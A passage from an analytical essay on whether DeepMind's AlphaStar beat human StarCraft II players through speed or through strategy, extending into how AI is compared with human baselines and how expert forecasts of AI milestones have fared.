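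To test the effect of speed, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under limits ranging from no actions to unlimited actions, using a single map, Protoss against Protoss, and a shortened training run. They rated each agent against a fixed set of other agents. Tighter limits made the agents much weaker, and, more surprisingly, looser limits also weakened them. The researchers suggested that the faster agents may have refined their unit control instead of learning varied strategies.

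TLO, one of the two professionals who lost to AlphaStar in December, had noticed something similar. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, he called its style before the new limits "a little bit degenerate", because it often favoured one type of unit and won with a single, perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied play soon after DeepMind tightened the limits. His account supports the critics' view that the December agents relied heavily on execution.

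The speed test is weak evidence for DeepMind's original claim. Extra speed did not help, but the opponents in the test were programs that could also place every command precisely. Extra speed could help much more against a person, who has to aim a mouse and can see only one screen. The agents also trained for a limited time, and a faster agent might need longer to learn good strategy as well as good unit control. To measure how much speed helped against professionals, DeepMind would have had to vary the limit in games against them.

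### What the camera did not restrict

AlphaStar's camera differed from a human player's. It covered a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units, and AlphaStar received the owner and position of enemy units outside it, but not their type. AlphaStar could still see and select its own units anywhere on the map, so Liu called it a "fake camera". People can select distant units with control groups, but they have to set the groups up first, and control groups are much less flexible.

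Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar could not act outside its camera view, but according to the *Nature* paper, only some actions, such as placing a building, needed a target inside the view. AlphaStar could target distant places more accurately than a person can. Inside the view it was less accurate, because it chose its targets from a coarse grid covering the whole map. Vinyals put its precision at about half the width of a mid-sized unit.

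AlphaStar also received some information that people have to infer or remember. Its input included a visible enemy's armour upgrades and how soon that enemy could attack again, and it could identify units hidden behind other units. Vinyals and colleagues thought that AlphaStar made little use of its ability to select units anywhere, because it had learned from people who could not do this. That is plausible, but they did not report testing AlphaStar without this ability.

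DeepMind's evidence that the conditions were fair came partly from TLO. He found AlphaStar's control excellent but not beyond what a person could theoretically do, and he noticed that it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places. He was well placed to judge because he had also played against the December version. But he had advised DeepMind on the restrictions and was an author of the paper, so his approval was not independent.

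### Weaknesses and the games against Serral

The new limits made AlphaStar's strategic weaknesses easier to see. In one game that Liu describes, a Zerg player defended with Lurkers, which attack while invisible. AlphaStar needed a detector, a unit that reveals invisible enemies, and could have built one, but its army advanced and retreated under fire for several minutes instead. In another game, the opponent secretly built a defensive cannon near AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar tried the usual response, which is to attack the cannon with workers before it is finished, but it divided the workers among several targets and lost.

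Liu also found the agents' strategies repetitive. In about 93% of its games, the Zerg agent built a second base and then attacked with Ravagers, a ranged unit. MaNa, who praised the new restrictions, told DeepMind that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

These games are relevant to his live win in January. The final agents had trained for 44 days and still failed to build a detector, a flaw that has little to do with moving a camera. Liu saw a similar flaw in the live game, where AlphaStar did nothing about an invisible scout watching its base. Korzekwa had already noticed in the ladder games that agents did not seem to learn defences against such tricks. The camera and the short training may both have contributed to the January loss, but such flaws probably played a larger part than he first thought.

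Even so, a newer version of AlphaStar reportedly won four out of five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, in late 2019. The games seem to have taken place at Blizzard's convention on 1 and 2 November. Members of the public could also play AlphaStar there, according to Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (2019). A spectator reported that AlphaStar's production and unit control were superb, but that two of its wins were very narrow. It lost the game it played as Terran, where it kept building units suited to stopping an early attack while Serral's late-game army destroyed them.

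Serral reportedly had no warm-up and was not using his own equipment, and another player at the event is said to have beaten AlphaStar 7–3. If two players were evenly matched, a given player would win 4–1 or better about 19% of the time. The result suggests that the restricted AlphaStar could compete with a top professional who was new to it, but not that it was the better player.

Other groups kept working on StarCraft after DeepMind declared the challenge complete. The *‘AlphaStar’ directory*, an online list of related research, includes work from 2023 on learning the game from recordings and on having language models play it. The program SCC beat professional players in June 2020. But Liu reports that it used the raw interface, apparently without a camera, and estimates its speed at about 295 EPM, compared with 182 for AlphaStar's final Protoss agent. SCC's wins are therefore more like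 AlphaStar's in December 2018 than a victory under the limits DeepMind adopted later.

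## What the case implies for measuring and forecasting AI

Korzekwa wanted the comparison to help show when AI will catch up with people, and forecasters can learn little about that from another win through speed. But even with a record of every command, he could not cleanly separate AlphaStar's decisions from its speed. He thought he could get closer by spending a few months learning the game and writing his own analysis software, but that he would still be unsure what counts as human performance. He expected the problem to be worse in other areas, such as driving, which has no simple win or loss, and writing novels, where there is no clear measure of quality. He tentatively suggested that people should worry less about comparing AI with humans directly and keep watching the broad course of progress.

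Korzekwa thought that, viewed broadly, AlphaStar had shown either that AI can plan far ahead, balance priorities, solve basic game theory problems and develop tactics that work, or that some tasks that seem to require all of these abilities do not require them, at least not at a high level.

If AlphaStar can plan, similar programs may soon do well at other work that needs planning. If StarCraft instead needs less planning than people thought, AlphaStar's wins are little evidence about such work. The more AlphaStar owed those wins to speed, the more likely it is that StarCraft needs less planning, at least from a very fast player. The direct comparison with human players, which Korzekwa wanted to rely on less, is therefore the best evidence for choosing between his two possibilities.

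The ladder games suggest that both are partly true. AlphaStar managed an economy and an army well enough to reach Grandmaster, but it failed to build a detector against invisible enemies. Gaps like this are why Canaan and colleagues warn against reading too much into a win. A person who plays Go better than anyone else could surely also play on a board of a different size, or lose on purpose, but most game-playing programs can't.

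### Are other tasks harder to compare?

Korzekwa's prediction combines the difficulty of judging who performed better with the difficulty of judging whether both sides faced the same task, and the two don't always occur together. Nobody disputes who won the AlphaStar games, but people argue about whether the task was the same, because StarCraft rewards speed and the two sides controlled the game differently. A novel mostly raises the first difficulty. Readers may disagree about whether it is good, but they don't care how fast the author typed, and they can judge it without knowing who wrote it.

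Board games avoid most of both problems. A person had to enter the position for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and place its stones on the board. Canaan and colleagues point out that a camera and a robot arm would not have made it a better Go player or the match any fairer. Board game matches have still drawn objections. IBM's team prepared openings for Deep Blue with the chess champion Garry Kasparov in mind before it beat him in 1997, and Kasparov complained that he had not been able to study its earlier games.

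Korzekwa's prediction is therefore plausible for tasks without an agreed score and for physical tasks in which speed matters, but it is too strong as a general rule. How quickly someone finds a mathematical proof doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, so proofs should be easier to compare than StarCraft games.

### Choosing the conditions

One approach is to give the program exactly the same limits as a human. Canaan and colleagues list seven ways the two sides can differ: the information they receive, how they can act, practice, knowledge others have prepared for them, computing power, exposure to fear and fatigue, and common sense. AlphaStar's critics mostly discussed information and action, where the program had the advantage. People have the advantage in common sense, because a newcomer to a video game can guess that coins are worth collecting and fire is worth avoiding.

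It is hard to know how many human limits to impose on a program. Even one that reads the screen can judge distances on it more accurately than a person, and a critic could go on to demand that it use a robot arm at a real keyboard. Canaan and colleagues think such demands would distract researchers from the problems that make games interesting. DeepMind acknowledged that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness and negotiated its conditions with professional players.

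Another approach is to set the limits safely below human ability, so that nobody has to find the exact human limit. Korzekwa thought 215 APM would be a reasonable cap because a professional had won with that peak in combat, the lowest he had found. A program that won under such a cap, with its accuracy limited as well, would almost certainly have made better decisions. A loss would be harder to interpret, since the program might have chosen well but too slowly. DeepMind's final limit was looser, allowing at least 264 APM.

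A third proposal, from the online discussion of Korzekwa's article, is to choose limits that force the program to use varied and interesting strategies, whether or not people share those limits. The commenter suggested delaying all the program's signals by 400 to 500 milliseconds. Perfect clicks would be less useful because the battle could change before they took effect, so the program would have to plan ahead. Researchers would also have only one number to set.

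DeepMind found that looser speed limits weakened its agents, which somewhat supports this idea. But another commenter objected that human players also look for every loophole in the game, and that much of the game's strategy came from that search. And a win under an artificial delay would not show how the program compares with a person.

The simplest way to compare AI with humans is to count only the result, since speed is useful in practical work. Canaan and colleagues add that cost also matters, since a superhuman program is not a practical replacement for a worker if it costs several times as much to run.

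The best way to limit an AI's speed and accuracy depends on what someone wants to predict. For forecasting which jobs AI will take over, results and cost matter most, and AlphaStar's speed would simply be an advantage. For judging whether success at StarCraft is a sign of good planning elsewhere, a strict cap on speed and accuracy is more useful. Matching human limits exactly is mainly useful to people who care about a fair contest.

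### Human baselines in recent AI research

StarCraft was well suited to comparing AI with people because its ladder placed AlphaStar on the same scale as about 90,000 human players. Most AI evaluations have no such scale, so researchers have to find people to attempt the same tasks. The result, called a human baseline, depends on whom they choose and what they allow those people to use.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing an AI system with a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school, using the same instructions, tools and answer format for both. For StarCraft, this would be a very low standard. Most adults have never played, so even the version of AlphaStar that had only imitated people would have far exceeded it. Comparing AlphaStar with MaNa sets a very high standard. Whether AlphaStar was above human level depends more on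 which people it is compared with than on any detail of its speed limit.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attributes contradictory headlines about AI and human ability partly to such choices. It proposes scales on which each level corresponds to a share of the whole range of human performance, rather than to an "average person" or an "expert". AlphaStar's rating above 99.8% of ranked players is roughly this kind of result, although they are not representative of people in general.

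Tools cause a problem that Korzekwa did not discuss. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which models build AI agents for business tasks, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours. They could use a coding assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared each attempt with the average of three successful builds by an automated agent running on the same model.

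The agent did worse than the stronger of the two people on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead. Because both sides could use Opus 4.8, the test roughly measures how much a person adds to the model, not how a person compares with it. Barring people from using the model would give a cleaner comparison, but they would be working in a way that many programmers have given up. Two people per task are also too few to show how much human performance varies.

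*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to disclose these choices. It asks them to state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. If a human comparison is not appropriate, developers should explain why and give readers another way to interpret the score, such as the results of earlier models. This is close to what Korzekwa recommended.

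*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, calls a rigorous human comparison necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a claim about AI's abilities. Readers also need to know which model the researchers tested and how they set it up. The name "AlphaStar" isn't specific enough, because it refers to the agents that beat MaNa, the one that lost to him and the ones that played on the ladder.

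This work supports Korzekwa's prediction that comparisons would not get easier. He expected the difficulty to come from unclear definitions of success and outputs that are hard to compare, but much of it comes from deciding which people to compare with AI and what tools and time to allow. Researchers have mostly responded by trying to make comparisons more carefully, which seems better than relying on them less.

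### StarCraft in the expert surveys

AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones. One was to beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, given only a video of the screen. AlphaStar received a list of units instead, so Korzekwa did not count the milestone as met.

Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's predictions, reports that the median answers gave the milestone a 10% chance of being reached by 2018, 50% by 2021 and 90% by 2026. AlphaStar beat MaNa in December 2018, so someone who overlooked the condition about the screen would conclude that AI had reached the milestone more than two years before the experts' 50% date. Levermore applied the condition and judged the milestone still unmet in February 2023, which makes the experts look too optimistic.

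The survey's definition of "feasible" complicates this, because it covers any task that one of the best-resourced labs could do in less than a year if it chose to. DeepMind had declared its StarCraft challenge complete in 2019 and had little reason to build a version that read the screen. In 2019, people who knew more about machine learning than Korzekwa did had given him the impression that such a version was not out of reach. Levermore counted only what labs had shown in public, which he acknowledged was probably conservative. The milestone may therefore have been feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it.

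Later surveys repeated the StarCraft question. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the 2016 answers with those from 2022, when the median date was 2025. He gives the 2016 survey's date as 2020, but Levermore's five years and Korzekwa's account both point to 2021. On that reading, the expected date moved four years later in the six years between surveys. Alexander found a similar pattern across the milestones, whose dates typically moved three years later. He suspected that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current date.

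*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. On average, the expected dates for the 32 repeated milestones moved one year earlier, but the StarCraft date did not change significantly. The survey included old milestones whether or not AI had already reached them, so including the StarCraft question does not show that the organisers considered it open.

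The same survey shows how much definitions matter for the larger forecasts. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years. Both definitions are based on results and cost, so a machine that does better work only because it is faster would still qualify.

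In his own informal survey in early 2019, Korzekwa asked about a stricter StarCraft milestone. Of the 20 people who gave usable answers, one had expected a program as strong as AlphaStar sooner, eight had expected it at around that time, seven had expected it later, and four had no expectation. The average expected date, weighted by how much respondents said they knew about StarCraft and AI, was nine months after the announcement.

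He then asked when they expected to see a public demonstration of a program that used only the pixels on the screen, had human-level speed and reactions, and was clearly better than the best players. The median answer was two years, and the weighted average was a little under four. Both were too early, since Levermore judged in February 2023 that even the easier milestone from the expert survey had not been met. Korzekwa thought he had not worded these questions carefully enough to support strong conclusions. The respondents may also have predicted what labs could do without considering whether any lab would try.

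The StarCraft forecasts are better evidence that labs lose interest in particular tests than that AI progress was slow, and they don't show that forecasters usually expect too much of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting world events), AI experts and the public had all expected less progress than occurred.

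Some newer forecasts use human effort to measure how hard a task is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster's date was 2028. This measure doesn't require AI to work at human speed, so it avoids the argument about AlphaStar's clicks. But someone still has to decide which experts to time and what tools to give them.

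### How long AI took to cross the human range

Another measure of AI progress is how long AI takes to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. Once the first useful systems appear, people will have plenty of warning before superhuman ones if this usually takes decades, but very little if it takes months.

Korzekwa (2020) estimated on an AI Impacts page that AI took about 21 years to cross the range of human skill at StarCraft. He put the start at 1998, when the original game came out, because people who write StarCraft-playing programs thought it had been possible from the beginning to write one that could beat someone who had just learned the game. He put the end at 2018, when AlphaStar beat MaNa.

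The page's table calls the end point "superhuman", but its text is more cautious. It points out that beating MaNa did not make AlphaStar the stronger player in general and places it only at a broadly high professional level. It adds that AlphaStar would compare less favourably if it could not give commands faster than a human can. The end date therefore changes with the definition:

| What the program must do | Date | Years after 1998 |
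|---|---|---|
| Beat a strong professional, without a camera and with loose speed limits | December 2018 | About 20 |
| Reach Grandmaster with a camera and tighter speed limits | 2019 | About 21 |
| Beat the best players at least half the time from a video of the screen | Not publicly by February 2023 | At least 24 |

Grandmaster is still below the top of the human range, so the 2019 result doesn't show AlphaStar crossing the whole range. This report gives no date for meeting the screen-only milestone, and Levermore's judgement from early 2023 is too old to show whether a system could meet it in 2026.

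The 20-year average also hides how uneven the progress was. Good amateurs could still defeat the best programs in August 2017, almost two decades into that period, but AlphaStar had passed many professionals by the time it beat MaNa about 16 months later. The estimate also begins with the original StarCraft and ends with its sequel. DeepMind only announced its project in November 2016, so the slow period may reflect how little effort went into the problem as much as how hard it was.

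A sudden jump like this may be what AI Impacts calls a discontinuity, an advance well above what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity's size by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same improvement. Grace and colleagues cite AI Impacts' 2021 investigation of discontinuities, which Korzekwa co-wrote, as an example of using similar past events to forecast AI. His 2019 article on AlphaStar does not discuss discontinuities.

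Korzekwa's findings still matter for anyone looking for a sudden jump in AI progress. Suppose the best StarCraft programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year, and a new one appeared 500 points above the previous best. That would be ten years of progress at once. But if 400 of those points came from a faster interface, better decisions would account for only 100 points, or two years of progress.

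Tighter limits can hide progress in the same way. Between December 2018 and October 2019, DeepMind trained AlphaStar for longer and extended it from one race to all three, but also restricted its speed and its view of the map. A chart of its best results against people would show a decline, from winning 10–0 against two professionals to ranking below about 180 players in Europe, even though the later version could play far more of the game. To measure the change, DeepMind would have had to run the old and new agents under the same limits against the same opponents.
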